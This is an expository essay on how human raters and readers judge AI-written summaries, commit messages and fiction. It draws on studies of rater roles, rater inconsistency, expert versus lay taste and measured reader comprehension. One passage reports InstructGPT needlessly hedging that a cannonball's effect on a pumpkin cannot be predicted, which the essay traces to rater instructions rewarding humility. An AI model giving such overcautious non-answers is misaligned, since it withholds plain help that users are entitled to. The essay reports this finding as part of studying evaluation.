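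Two evaluators then scored messages for 50 of the commits from 1 to 5, without knowing their source. These are the averages for the developers and for GPT-5.5 at its higher reasoning setting:

| Message | Clarity | Completeness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own | 3.68 | 3.18 | 4.01 |
| GPT-5.5, diff only | 4.33 | 3.37 | 4.59 |
| GPT-5.5, diff and issue | 4.53 | 3.49 | 4.63 |

The issue improved clarity in all four model settings and completeness in three. The most surprising result is the developers' low score for correctness, since they had made the changes themselves. Some of them surely made mistakes, but a message could get full marks only if the diff or the issue supported every statement in it, and a message with "unsupported information" could drop to 3. A developer who truthfully wrote that a customer had phoned to complain would have lost points, just as Reddit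 posters lost points for true facts they had left out of their posts.

### How a true detail can lose

An illustration with invented numbers shows why this happens even when raters reason well. Suppose Mara writes her own summary of her email for Tom. She adds that customs is holding the pumps because of a missing certificate, which the email doesn't mention. If this is true, it is worth +4 to Tom, whose customer is bound to ask about the cause. If it is false, it is worth −3, because Tom will misinform the customer. A contractor who has seen only the email thinks the detail is 30% likely to be true, and values it at

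0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × (−3) = −0.9

The contractor therefore prefers the same summary without the detail. If p is the probability that the detail is true, including it has an expected value of 4p − 3(1 − p), or 7p − 3, which is positive only when p is above 3/7, about 43%.

The contractor has made no mistake, but Mara knows from the customs letter on her desk that the detail is worth +4. The summary that wins the comparison is therefore the worse one for Tom. Hiring more contractors wouldn't help, because they would all see the same email.

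The contractor's rule is right for a model that has seen only the email. If the model mentions a missing certificate, it is guessing, and if 30% of such guesses are true, they lower the text's value to readers by 0.9 on average, so training should discourage them. Raters' choices can thus teach a model good behaviour and still be an unfair test of the creator. In that case, a high win rate over creators' texts exaggerates how much better the model's texts are for readers.

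Hiding the source of each text, which designers do for good reasons, makes the problem worse. Suppose that 95% of the unsupported details in creators' summaries are true, compared with 10% of those in models' summaries, and that a quarter of all such details come from creators. If a true detail is worth 4 and a false one −3, a rater who knew the source would value a creator's detail at 3.65 and a model's at −2.3. A rater who doesn't know the source should give each detail about a 31% chance of being true, value it at about −0.8, and reject it, whether it came from a creator or a model.

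The threshold also depends on the stakes. If the penalty for a false detail were only 1, as it might be in a light-hearted Reddit post, a detail would be worth including whenever it was more than 20% likely to be true. A rulebook that always deducts the same number of points for unsupported facts can't reflect this.

### What imitation teaches

A model trained to imitate text written with private information learns to include the kind of detail that depends on that information, without having the information. So the fact that creators' details are usually true doesn't by itself justify training models to imitate creators.

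To see how, write x for the email, y for the creator's summary and z for what the creator knows from elsewhere. The creator chooses y after seeing both x and z. The model sees only x, so the best it can do under the imitation objective is to match the average over everything the creator might have known:

π(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) · P(y | x, z), summed over the possible values of z

Suppose 40% of creators who summarize emails about shipments stuck in customs add a cause from their own knowledge. Of these causes, 40% are missing certificates, 30% strikes and 30% inspections. A model that imitates the creators perfectly will add each cause with the same frequency, but its choice will be unrelated to the actual shipment. When it adds a cause, it will be right with probability 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3², or 34%. By the earlier formula, each added cause is then worth −0.62 on average, even though every creator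 in the training data told the truth. Always naming the most common cause would still be right only 40% of the time, below the 43% threshold.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega et al., 2021) describes a related problem in models that choose actions by predicting what would come next in a record of past behaviour. If a hidden factor influenced the recorded actions, a model can mistake its own actions for evidence about the task, which the paper calls a delusion. For example, a creator's note saying "missing certificate" is good evidence that a certificate is missing, because the creator knew. The same words provide no such evidence when the model generates them, but it may continue as if it had learned a fact and advise Tom to send the paperwork again.

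The paper is about control, so applying it to summaries is an extrapolation. Its remedy is to train the model to treat its own actions as interventions, meaning things it has brought about, and to learn only from their effects. The researchers also note that the problem disappears when there is no hidden factor, and that it may not matter much in many domains. A summary whose creator used only the source text would have no hidden factor.

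Some evidence suggests that examples written with private information lead models to invent facts. In the news summarization study, for instance, the BBC opening sentences made a model less faithful to the articles.

The study by Ren and colleagues offers a more recent hint. In one condition, they gave the models a similar earlier commit from the same project, with the developer's message, as an example. The models' messages became even more similar to developers' messages on every automatic measure, but evaluators' scores for clarity, completeness and correctness fell in all four model settings. Correctness dropped by 0.10 to 0.27 points. Ren and colleagues suggest that irrelevant details from the example may have leaked into the new message or distracted the model from the actual change. That isn't quite the mechanism described above, and both studies put examples in a prompt instead of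 training on them. Still, in both cases, anyone who judged a model by its resemblance to human-written text would have missed the damage.

### Supplying the missing context

The problems with raters and with imitation both arise because the creator knew z and the rater or the model lacked it. The obvious remedy is to supply z. If Mara's letter from customs were in the model's input, the model could base its report of the missing certificate on the letter.

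The rater needs to see the letter too. Otherwise a true detail the model took from the letter will look invented, and training will teach the model to ignore the letter's new information. Ren and colleagues showed their evaluators the issues as well as the diffs. If the raters had seen only the diffs, as in the study by Zhang and colleagues, the issues might have lowered the models' scores.

Designers can also fix the examples that the model learns to imitate. They can delete every fact that the source text doesn't support, which stops the model from learning to guess but throws away what the creator knew. Or they can add the missing facts to the source text, which teaches the model to use such facts when it has them. This works only if someone can find out where the facts came from.

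Often nobody can recover the context behind a code change. Ren and colleagues began with 249,830 Apache commits and had to drop 57% because they contained no recognizable reference to an issue. Li, Faragó and colleagues identified eight kinds of context that a GPT-4 system had missed, and built tools to retrieve only three, all from the code itself. They considered matching commits to unlinked issues automatically, but existing methods found the right link only 10% to 50% of the time. They also considered running the software before and after each change to see what it fixed, but could get only a third of the versions to compile and run.

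More context can also distract models, as the example commits did in Ren and colleagues' work. When Li, Faragó and colleagues gave GPT-4 all the context at once instead of one piece at a time, its commit messages got worse. The kind of context matters too. Knowing an author's age, gender and race barely helped models identify the emotions in a post, presumably because a model can't infer from them what had happened to the author that day.

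Some of what creators know is unwritten until they choose to mention it, so the only way to learn it is to ask them. One Apache developer removed a line from a file and explained that "this happens when you copy paste and don't think about what you're doing". The diff shows the removal, but only the developer could have explained how the line got there.

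## What a rater's preference stands for, and how it depends on the rater

Raters can't supply what only the creator knows, but designers still train models on raters' choices, so they need some idea of what a choice means. When the contractor picks summary C of Mara's email, the choice could be a guess at what the designers would have picked, evidence about which summary is best, or something like a vote. Each interpretation calls for different raters and questions, and most projects don't specify which one they want.

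### Extension, evidence and authority

Coyne distinguishes three roles that raters can play. In the first, extension, raters do what the designers would do if they had time. A contractor comparing summaries, for example, should pick the one the designers would have picked. If the designers later look at the comparison and disagree, they can overrule the contractor without losing anything, because they never wanted an independent opinion.

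When a rater's choice serves as evidence, it gives designers a reason to change their minds. If a pharmacist marks an answer about dosage as wrong, designers who liked the answer should reconsider, because the pharmacist probably knows better. Raters' choices can also be evidence of what a community thinks. Whether a joke is offensive depends largely on what people find offensive, so designers might ask members of the community, or people who know it well.

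In the authority role, raters settle a question even for people who disagree with their decision, as a parliament does. A company doesn't give contractors this authority just by hiring them. Coyne suggests that a group of raters could have some of this authority if they were a random or representative sample of the public and the designers agreed to be bound by their decisions.

The roles have different consequences for how designers should run a project:

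| Role | Whom to hire | What to ask | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which output best fits company policy? | Compare them with the designers' own answers | Majority |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant expertise | Given what you know, is this true? | See whether raters agree | Usually majority |
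| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community | Would most people find this offensive? | Agreement is not a good test | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random or representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Agreement is not a good test | By a fair procedure, perhaps majority rule |

The last two columns depend on what disagreement means. If raters are extending the designers' judgment, each comparison has one right answer, and a rater who dissents is wrong. Factual questions also have one right answer, and a majority can be more reliable than a single rater. If three raters judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time. But if each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time. Raters could be this inaccurate when judging true details that look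 invented to anyone who has seen only the source text.

If the goal is to learn what a community thinks, a 60–40 split is the answer, and recording only the majority's view discards most of that information. If a group of raters never disagreed, that would be reason to doubt that it represented the community.

Coyne argues that designers can't coherently combine extension with authority, because raters who represent the public must be independent of the designers. If a company recruits 1,000 people at random to decide which political questions its assistant should answer, then dismisses the 400 who disagree with its staff, the remaining 600 no longer represent the public, and the company learns only what it already thought. Coaching raters with the designers' worked examples, or overruling them when they depart from the designers' view, has a similar effect. Coyne also worries that a company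 could call the result the public's decision, and so appear to pass on responsibility for harm while keeping control.

Evidence can be combined with authority. A jury's verdict carries weight partly because jurors are likely to be right and partly because of how a court selects them. Extension and evidence usually conflict, since the designers' opinion and the truth are different targets, but they are compatible if the designers want raters to find the truth.

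Coyne recommends giving different questions to different people. Designers can decide on tone themselves, ask experts about dosages, ask a community what offends it, and seek binding public input on whether a model should take sides in political controversies.

### InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* identifies three groups whose preferences InstructGPT reflects. The first is the contractors, who were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The second is OpenAI's researchers, who wrote the contractors' instructions and answered questions about difficult cases. The third is the customers whose requests the researchers used, who came from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI's own employees. The paper doesn't claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences.

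Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension. The researchers tested applicants on comparisons and generally turned down those who agreed with them less than 75% of the time, which makes sense if the aim is to reproduce the researchers' judgments. But they also selected people for their ability to recognize content that different groups would find sensitive, which is closer to hiring experts. The researchers told contractors to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" but didn't make clear whose idea of helpfulness to use. Coyne suspects that this kind of vagueness explains some of the disagreement among raters. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and most comparisons went to only one of them, so the data rarely shows where they would have disagreed.

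One of InstructGPT's faults probably came from the researchers' instructions to raters. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. The researchers point out that the pumpkin would very likely explode, and suspect that the model hedged because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility. If so, the raters' choices partly reflected that instruction, whether or not they liked such answers themselves.

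*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) took nearly the opposite approach and for the most part let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". The Anthropic researchers wanted to test a training method, not to define the words. Workers asked a model for help with tasks of their own choosing and picked the better of two replies at each turn. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the worse one. Reward models trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance at predicting choices about the other. A rater's preference between the same two replies can therefore reverse when the rater is asked a different question.

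Anthropic chose workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations. It didn't filter them by agreement and banned only a few, for very poor work. Coyne therefore classifies the project as evidence, though it's not obvious what it was evidence of. Selecting thoughtful people made sense if helpfulness is a fact that such people can detect, but not if the aim was to learn what the public finds helpful, because people who hold sophisticated conversations with a chatbot are not typical of the public. The researchers also discussed hard cases with workers in a chat channel, which, as Coyne notes, mixed their own judgments with the workers'.

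Anthropic also hired professional writers to compose high-quality replies, and the workers preferred the model's replies to the writers' about 57% of the time. Each worker could decide what "helpful" meant, so this shows a modest preference among people applying different standards. Bai and colleagues warn that the result may not represent performance on real tasks.

### No deputy for the creator

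In none of Coyne's three roles is the rater acting for the person who wrote the text. In the extension role, the contractor acts for the designers. In the evidence role, the contractor's choice helps the designers learn a fact or a community's opinion. In the authority role, the contractor represents the public. Mara is one member of that public, so she has no more say than anyone else over summaries of her own email.

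Designers could partly fill this gap within the scheme by deciding that raters should try to identify what creators meant. OpenAI's researchers did something like this when they told raters to consider the purpose of a Reddit post. Raters' judgments then become evidence of what Mara meant. But agreement among raters, the usual check on factual evidence, could fail badly. Seven contractors might all conclude that she was only reporting a delay and miss that she was hinting at a new hire.

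A real deputy would do more than estimate Mara's meaning. The arrangement would resemble extension, with Mara in the designers' place. She would hire people who had predicted her choices well, ask them which summary she would want, compare their answers with her own, and overrule them when she disagreed. A deputy would choose A even while believing that B was better for Tom, much as a lawyer argues for a client. The deputy would also promote Mara's case for a new hire, which goes beyond the duty not to misrepresent her. Mara might find one suitable colleague, but nobody could find a deputy for everyone who wrote a post in OpenAI's Reddit dataset.

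### Whether there is a preference to record

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a rater's recorded choice often doesn't express a judgment, though designers assume it does, whatever role they give raters. They draw on survey research. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question again months later. They had no real opinion but answered anyway, and researchers call such answers non-attitudes. In other cases, people construct a preference on the spot from whatever they happen to notice, so a change of wording can change the answer.

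Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both problems in two datasets that use 100-point scales. In PRISM, which contains people's ratings of chatbot replies, they found 44 cases in which the same person scored the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One person gave a chatbot's short answer to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They put the West case in the second group because a neutral answer can look either balanced or evasive.

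These proportions describe only cases that the researchers had picked out as inconsistent, so they don't show that most ratings reflect no real preference. The same person's scores differed by 15 points or more in about 20% of 683 pairs of identical or very similar items. The classification also depends heavily on content. The researchers assume that a greeting gives nobody a basis for a preference, so conflicting scores for a greeting count as a non-attitude almost by definition. Those scores might instead have depended on which other replies the person had just read.

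In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. When the researchers considered two prompts to have the same meaning, a person's ratings of them were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. But the reworded prompt asked for a plan to "maximize reactor power output", which a hurried reader could mistake for an engineering question. This person may have misread the prompt rather than lacked an opinion about sabotage, though either would produce bad training data.

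Inconsistent ratings also change the overall result instead of averaging out. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this may be arithmetic, because someone who scores nearly everything at 95 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these raters would produce a better reward model. They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so designers can't easily screen for it when hiring.

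All this evidence comes from scores, and choosing between two summaries is probably easier than placing one of them on a 100-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people often have stable preferences when one output is clearly better. The contractor would surely reject a garbled summary of Mara's email again next month, but might not make the same choice between B and C. Designers could check by repeating a small share of the comparisons without telling the raters. Repetition wouldn't show that one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean reassuring, because each would choose consistently.

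### Disagreement without error

Such differences of interpretation and taste seem to be common. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets in which several people had judged the same pairs of chatbot responses. The people disagreed about which response was better in 39% of pairs in one dataset, MultiPref, and 24% in the other, HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of these disagreements and labelled the likely causes, often more than one per case. These were the most common causes they found in both datasets:

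| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

One requester asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses were 356 and 53 words long. Someone planning an anniversary present might want the long one, while someone standing in a shop would want the short one, and the rater doesn't know which of them asked. Another requester told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described itself as a robust and scalable server, and the other just displayed a command prompt. Both are reasonable interpretations, and only the requester knows which one they wanted.

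The causes given for the raters' disagreements are the researchers' interpretations, and three researchers who labelled the same examples agreed only moderately, with a kappa just under 0.6. Even so, few of the raters' disagreements look like carelessness.

Standard training hides these splits. Zhang and colleagues fitted a reward model to the raters' combined scores in HelpSteer2, which run from 1 to 5. The model predicted an average gap of 1.57 points between two responses when raters had agreed on the better one, and 1.34 points when they had strongly preferred opposite responses. An assistant trained against this model would be rewarded almost as much for satisfying one side of a divided group as for satisfying a group that agreed. Under extension, that does no harm if the designers happen to agree with the favored side. If the designers hired the raters to show the range of opinion in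 a community, this training discards that information.

### The discretion that designers give away

Written principles reduce this freedom but don't remove it. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) compares raters with judges, who also apply general principles to cases that the principles don't settle. Suppose designers tell the contractor that a summary should give the most urgent fact and convey what the writer wanted. B does better on the first principle and A on the second, so the contractor has to decide which matters more. A judge would normally give reasons that another court could review, but the contractor just clicks on a summary.

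Buyl and colleagues tried to measure this discretion using 21 principles from *Collective Constitutional AI*, a project that collected principles from the public. For each pair of responses, GPT-4o judged which one followed each principle better, or whether neither did. If at least one principle favoured a response and none favoured the other, the researchers called this a consensus. They then calculated

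arbitrariness = share of consensus cases in which the rater chose the other response

This was 28.9% in the harmlessness part of Anthropic's 2022 data, and 14.4% for the general preferences in a second dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF.

"Arbitrariness" seems too strong a word for these figures. Anthropic's workers never saw the 21 principles, which came later, and were free to apply their own. The consensus is also GPT-4o's reading of the principles. When GPT-4o made the choices itself, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so about 9% of the time on the Anthropic data. So the 28.9% includes workers' careless choices, differences in values, and GPT-4o's mistakes.

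The 15% to 20% of pairs in which principles conflicted are more informative. In the Anthropic data, workers tended to favour responses that rejected conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty over responses that were more helpful or that protected free speech. This is unsurprising in data about harm, but no principle took priority every time, and nobody had told the workers how to rank the principles. A designer who trains a model on these choices adopts the workers' ranking, probably without having seen it.

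### Trained writers and general readers

Professionals and crowdworkers ranked human translations very differently. The disagreement was even clearer in fiction, where two groups of readers compared the same passages and chose opposite winners.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports an experiment in which 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing imitated 50 celebrated authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. Each writer received 20 sample passages by the author, a description of the author's style and an outline of the new passage's content. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same material as a prompt. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers recruited online then compared human and AI passages without knowing which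 was which. The writers never judged their own passages.

The researchers report the results as odds ratios. Each one divides the odds that the AI passage wins by the odds that the human passage wins. Since one wins whenever the other loses, an AI win rate of p gives

odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] / [(1 − p) / p] = (p / (1 − p))²

An odds ratio of 0.13 therefore means that readers chose the AI passage about 27% of the time, and 1.82 means about 57%. The table gives the odds ratios with the corresponding AI win rates:

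| Question and type of model | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Better written, prompted model | 0.13 (27%) | 1.82 (57%) |
| Closer to the author's style, prompted model | 0.16 (29%) | 1.06 (51%) |
| Better written, fine-tuned model | 1.87 (58%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| Closer to the author's style, fine-tuned model | 8.16 (74%) | 16.65 (80%) |

With prompted models, a designer who asked trained writers which passages were better written would conclude that the model should learn from people, but one who asked general readers would conclude that the model already wrote better than people.

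The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the books of each of 30 living authors. They split the books into short passages, had GPT-4o describe the content of each, and trained the model to produce the passage from the description. They left out of the training data the original passages that the writers and the models would later have to recreate. Once the models were fine-tuned, the trained writers preferred the AI passages too.

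This stage of training was imitation learning with the creator's own text as the target, and it used no rater's choices. Expert raters preferred the model's output more often after it learned to copy creators more closely. A high win rate is therefore not always a reason to move away from creators' texts, and may even result from training on them.

Fine-tuning also removed habits that the trained writers disliked. An AI-text detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted passages, trained writers were less likely to choose those the detector rated as more machine-like, partly because of clichés, while general readers showed no such aversion.

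The human opponents were imitators too. They had 20 passages to learn from, while the fine-tuned model had the author's complete works. The researchers didn't compare the model's passages with the real authors' own, since judges might have recognized those or found them online. The 58% therefore shows only that the model beat talented young writers at imitating Han Kang and others.

### What the two groups were looking for

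*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) describes the same experiment with a different group of 131 lay judges. The writers, the number of pairs and the experts' agreement scores all match, so the experts' choices seem to be the same ones, and this is not an independent replication. The paper counts the majority verdict of three experts on each pair instead of their individual choices. By this count, experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of prompted pairs. The AI win rate among experts falls from about 27% of individual choices to 17% of majority verdicts only because the researchers combined the votes differently.

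After fine-tuning, a majority of the experts preferred the AI passage for quality in 62.2% of pairs, and a majority of the lay judges did in 68.9%. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found no significant difference between the groups, although the 2025 paper had found a clear one. The later analysis could easily have missed a gap of this size, because it had only 90 majority verdicts per group, whereas the earlier one had 2,160 individual choices about quality.

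The follow-up's main contribution is an analysis of the judges' written reasons. Lay judges tended to praise passages that flowed well and were easy to follow. One of them asked why the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "so unbearably long". Wallace was known for very long sentences, so this judge was marking the passage down for accurately imitating that part of his style. But if the judge didn't know whose style it was, the complaint fairly described what the passage was like to read. Experts wrote longer explanations and paid more attention to the narrator's perspective and to how particular images worked.

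The researchers later interviewed 21 of the experts and showed them cases in which they had preferred an AI passage. One admitted to looking "primarily for just readability" and worried about having chosen the easier passage over the more distinctive one. This expert had made a real choice but, on reflection, didn't endorse the criterion behind it. Others began to value writing for the process and intention behind it, which raters can't see in a blind comparison. A designer who trains a model on the experts' blind choices would therefore train it to a standard that some of them no longer accept.

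### Readers as sets of weights

One way to describe these differences is to treat each reader as giving different weights to the same features of a text. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, start from the formula

value of text i to reader j = Σ (weight reader j gives feature f) × (amount of feature f in text i)

Suppose a model's story scores 0.9 for readability and 0.3 for thematic variety, while a person's story scores 0.4 and 0.8. A reader who gives readability a weight of 0.7 and variety a weight of 0.3 values the model's story at 0.72 and the person's at 0.52. A reader with the weights reversed values them at 0.48 and 0.68. If a designer averages the two sets of weights, both stories score 0.60, even though each reader prefers one story to the other.

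Marco and colleagues applied this idea to 1,471 stories and 101 readers from five earlier studies. They measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, vocabulary, range of topics and changes in sentiment. For each reader, they fitted a model to predict which of two stories the reader would prefer. They used random forests, which allow features to interact, instead of the simple sum. They estimated each feature's weight from how much it helped the prediction.

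The readers fell into two groups. The first, mostly lay readers, gave weight to sentence structure, vocabulary and readability. Thematic range, rhythm and changes in sentiment mattered more to the second group, mostly critics and professional writers. The share of choices that favoured AI stories ranged from 58% in a study with business students to 2% in one with literary experts.

However, readers in different studies read different stories. The business students compared a small model's film synopses with those of average writers, while the experts at the other extreme compared AI stories with fiction from *The New Yorker*. In another study, six critics compared GPT-4 with a single novelist, Patricio Pron, and strongly preferred Pron. Any feature that separated Pron's writing from GPT-4's would help predict the critics' choices, whether or not they cared about it. So differences between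 the stories may explain part of the split between readers. Chakrabarty and colleagues provide better evidence that readers differ, because both groups judged the same pairs.

### Hume's qualified judges

When experts and the public disagree, a designer might reasonably side with the experts. David Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) makes the classic case for this. Hume accepted that beauty depends on how people respond, but denied that everyone's response is equally good. He retold a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste the same wine. One notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds a key on a leather strap. Hume defined the standard of taste as the joint verdict of true judges, who have good sense, fine perception, practice, experience in comparing works, and freedom from prejudice.

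Hume's view would give the 28 trained writers' choices much more weight than the 516 general readers'. The agreement scores offer some support for this. On quality, the trained writers' kappa was 0.41 for the prompted passages and 0.67 for the fine-tuned ones, compared with 0.08 and 0.12 for the general readers. A kappa of 0.67 means that two trained writers agreed on roughly five pairs out of six. The group was fairly evenly divided between AI and human passages, so they were apparently responding to something in the particular passages.

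But the experts agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.41. They were aged between 25 and 35, and nearly all had the same kind of degree, so their agreement may partly reflect what their teachers taught them to dislike. Critics from another tradition might agree with each other just as well but make different choices. Hume accepted some differences in taste, and thought that a reader might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty without being wrong at any age. But this doesn't tell a designer which qualified judge to follow when two of them disagree.

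Relying on good judges also risks circularity if people identify them by their liking for good books. Hume replied that whether a critic has practice or is free from prejudice is a question of fact, which people can investigate separately. That works reasonably well for practice, but fine perception is harder to establish because a novel rarely contains independent proof of what a critic claims to perceive in it.

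A critic who cited the experts' 27% as proof that AI writing was bad can't ignore their 58% after fine-tuning without explaining why expert judgment counted in the first case but not the second.

Hume's account implies that expertise doesn't carry over from one kind of text to another. He held that critics should take the point of view of a work's intended audience and judge the work by how well it achieves its purpose. A degree in creative writing therefore doesn't qualify someone to judge a summary of Mara's email. A qualified judge would need to know what a manager can use in the ten minutes before a phone call, and would judge better after hearing how the call went.

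## Whether the output works for its reader

Once Tom has made his phone call, he can report how it went, which is better evidence about the summary than a rater's guess beforehand. Designers can express reader utility as a change in what the reader understands, decides or does:

utility = expected result with the output − expected result with the alternative

The alternative might be the original text, another summary or nothing at all. Suppose Tom would give the customer the right date 95% of the time after reading summary B, and 80% of the time after skimming Mara's email. Summary B would then improve his accuracy by 15 percentage points. Nobody can observe both results for the same call, so researchers randomly assign different outputs to different readers and compare the average results.

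Satisfaction differs from utility, because Tom might enjoy a smooth summary and then give the customer the wrong date. Users' ratings can also depend on what they expected. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) compared people's opinions of a model, both before and after they worked with it, with scores for what they produced. It found that their evaluations reflected expectations more than performance. A rater who judges what Tom needs is predicting utility and may be wrong. Mara's wish to be understood only partly overlaps with Tom's interests, since he can understand her hint perfectly and still get no help from it on the phone.

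Each of the usual measures leaves something out:

| Measure | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension questions | Whether readers learned particular facts | Anything the questions don't cover, and whether readers can use the facts |
| Task success | Whether readers achieved a goal | How much was due to skill or luck |
| Time | How much effort readers needed | Whether fast readers skipped something important |
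| Later choices | What readers did with what they learned | Which of many influences caused the choice |

### Plain-language medical summaries

Medical research is a good place to compare whether readers like a text with whether they understand it, because many journals publish summaries for people without medical training. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, publishes one with each review. *RELAY* (Chan, Han et al., 2026) tested whether a summary works better when a model writes it for one particular reader.

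Fifty people without medical training each worked through six Cochrane reviews. For the first three, they read the published summary. For the other three, they asked a GPT-5.2 chatbot at least three questions about the review's abstract, and the model used the conversation to write them a personal summary. They then answered questions, selected by medical annotators, about the review's motivation and results.

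The average comprehension score rose from 9.03 with the published summaries to 9.83 with the personal ones. Of the 50 people, 27 did better with the personal summaries and 13 did worse. On average, they also rated the personal summaries higher on all nine scales, including simplicity and how well the summary explained unfamiliar ideas. But a person's ratings didn't predict their comprehension, as no correlation was larger than 0.08 in either direction. With only 50 people, a true correlation of around 0.3 could still produce a figure that low.

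The personal summaries may not explain all of the improvement in scores. Participants had already discussed the abstract with a chatbot, which could have taught them some of the answers. They also read the published summaries first, so practice may have helped, although scores jumped when they switched to the personal summaries and didn't rise steadily before that. Also, 33 of the 83 people who finished the first stage dropped out before the last.

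The main drawback of giving a model information about its reader was less reliable explanations. Chan and colleagues tested this in a separate automatic evaluation of five models. When GPT-5.2 received a reader's profile as a list of attributes, the share of its explanatory claims that the evaluation could confirm fell from 64% to 51%, while the share of its simplified claims that the abstract supported fell only from 97.6% to 95.2%. The evaluation checked explanations against five short extracts from medical papers, so some unconfirmed claims were probably true. Summaries rarely reinforced bias about protected groups. The highest rate was 6.5%, from a small model that received the profile as a first-person story.

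Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) found the opposite for comprehension in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* They took 50 biomedical abstracts with human-written plain-language summaries and had GPT-4 write six more summaries of each, most with instructions to emphasize a particular quality, such as simplicity. They asked 150 online workers without medical training to read the summaries and answer three multiple-choice questions on each one. The questions were the same for every version.

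Readers rated the human and GPT-4 summaries about equally for simplicity, coherence, informativeness and faithfulness, but they answered significantly more questions correctly after reading the human ones. When they wrote down what they remembered, there was no significant difference. Three standard readability formulas scored the GPT-4 summaries as easier to read. A designer could therefore have judged the GPT-4 summaries better by the formulas, about equal by the ratings, or worse by the questions.

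When a rating was one standard deviation higher, the share of correct answers was 4 to 5 percentage points higher on average. So a reader who thinks a summary is clear is slightly more likely to have understood it, but the link is too weak to tell from ratings which version helps more.

The two experiments don't contradict each other. Chan and colleagues used a much newer model, and their readers could ask about whatever confused them. Guo and colleagues don't know what made the human summaries easier to understand, so it's hard to say which of these differences mattered.

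Other studies collect only ratings. In *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews* (Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker, 2025), 13 people judged summaries of 18 reviews without knowing who or what had written them. They considered 64% of ChatGPT's summaries good enough to submit with the review, compared with 36% of the published ones. The difference is large, but two of the study's co-authors made half of the assessments. The judges also answered no questions about the content, and in Guo's experiment only such questions revealed the human summaries' advantage.

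A model can still help readers a good deal when the alternative is the original text. Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, gave 4,563 people either difficult passages or versions that Google's Gemini had simplified. Simplification raised accuracy on five-option questions from 44.3% to 48.2% overall, and by 14.6 percentage points for medical papers. The overall gain was about the same when readers could no longer see the text, so it didn't come only from finding the answers faster. In the passage with the largest gain, Gemini changed "emphysematous destruction of lung parenchyma" to damage to the lung tissue from emphysema, and explained what emphysema is.

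Readers of the simplified versions were also more confident, even in subjects where their accuracy improved little. Guidroz and colleagues conclude that confidence is a poor proxy for comprehension. Their participants were survey-takers with no particular reason to care about the material, so the effect could be larger or smaller for a patient with the disease.

### Supreme Court decisions

In an earlier experiment, from July 2023, ratings matched comprehension. For *Translating Legalese*, Ash, Kesari and colleagues (2024) recruited 120 people, half of them with college degrees, to each read summaries of five US Supreme Court decisions. Each summary was written either by legal professionals, taken from the website Justia, or by GPT-4 at the reading level of a 12- or 13-year-old.

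Nearly everyone could identify the area of law. When asked which way the court had decided, readers of GPT-4's summaries were right about 80% of the time, which the researchers report as an 11% increase over readers of Justia's. They also thought GPT-4's summaries were clearer and had a better level of detail, and were more willing to send them to a friend. The ratings favoured GPT-4 most strongly among people without a degree. The paper doesn't break down comprehension by education, so it doesn't show whether these readers also learned more.

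The test was easy because the question about the decision had only two possible answers. If everyone who didn't know the answer guessed, 80% correct answers would mean that 60% of readers knew it. The researchers had also told GPT-4 to write each summary to persuade readers to agree with the court. Such a summary makes it fairly obvious which side won, but it's less useful to a citizen trying to decide whether the court was right.

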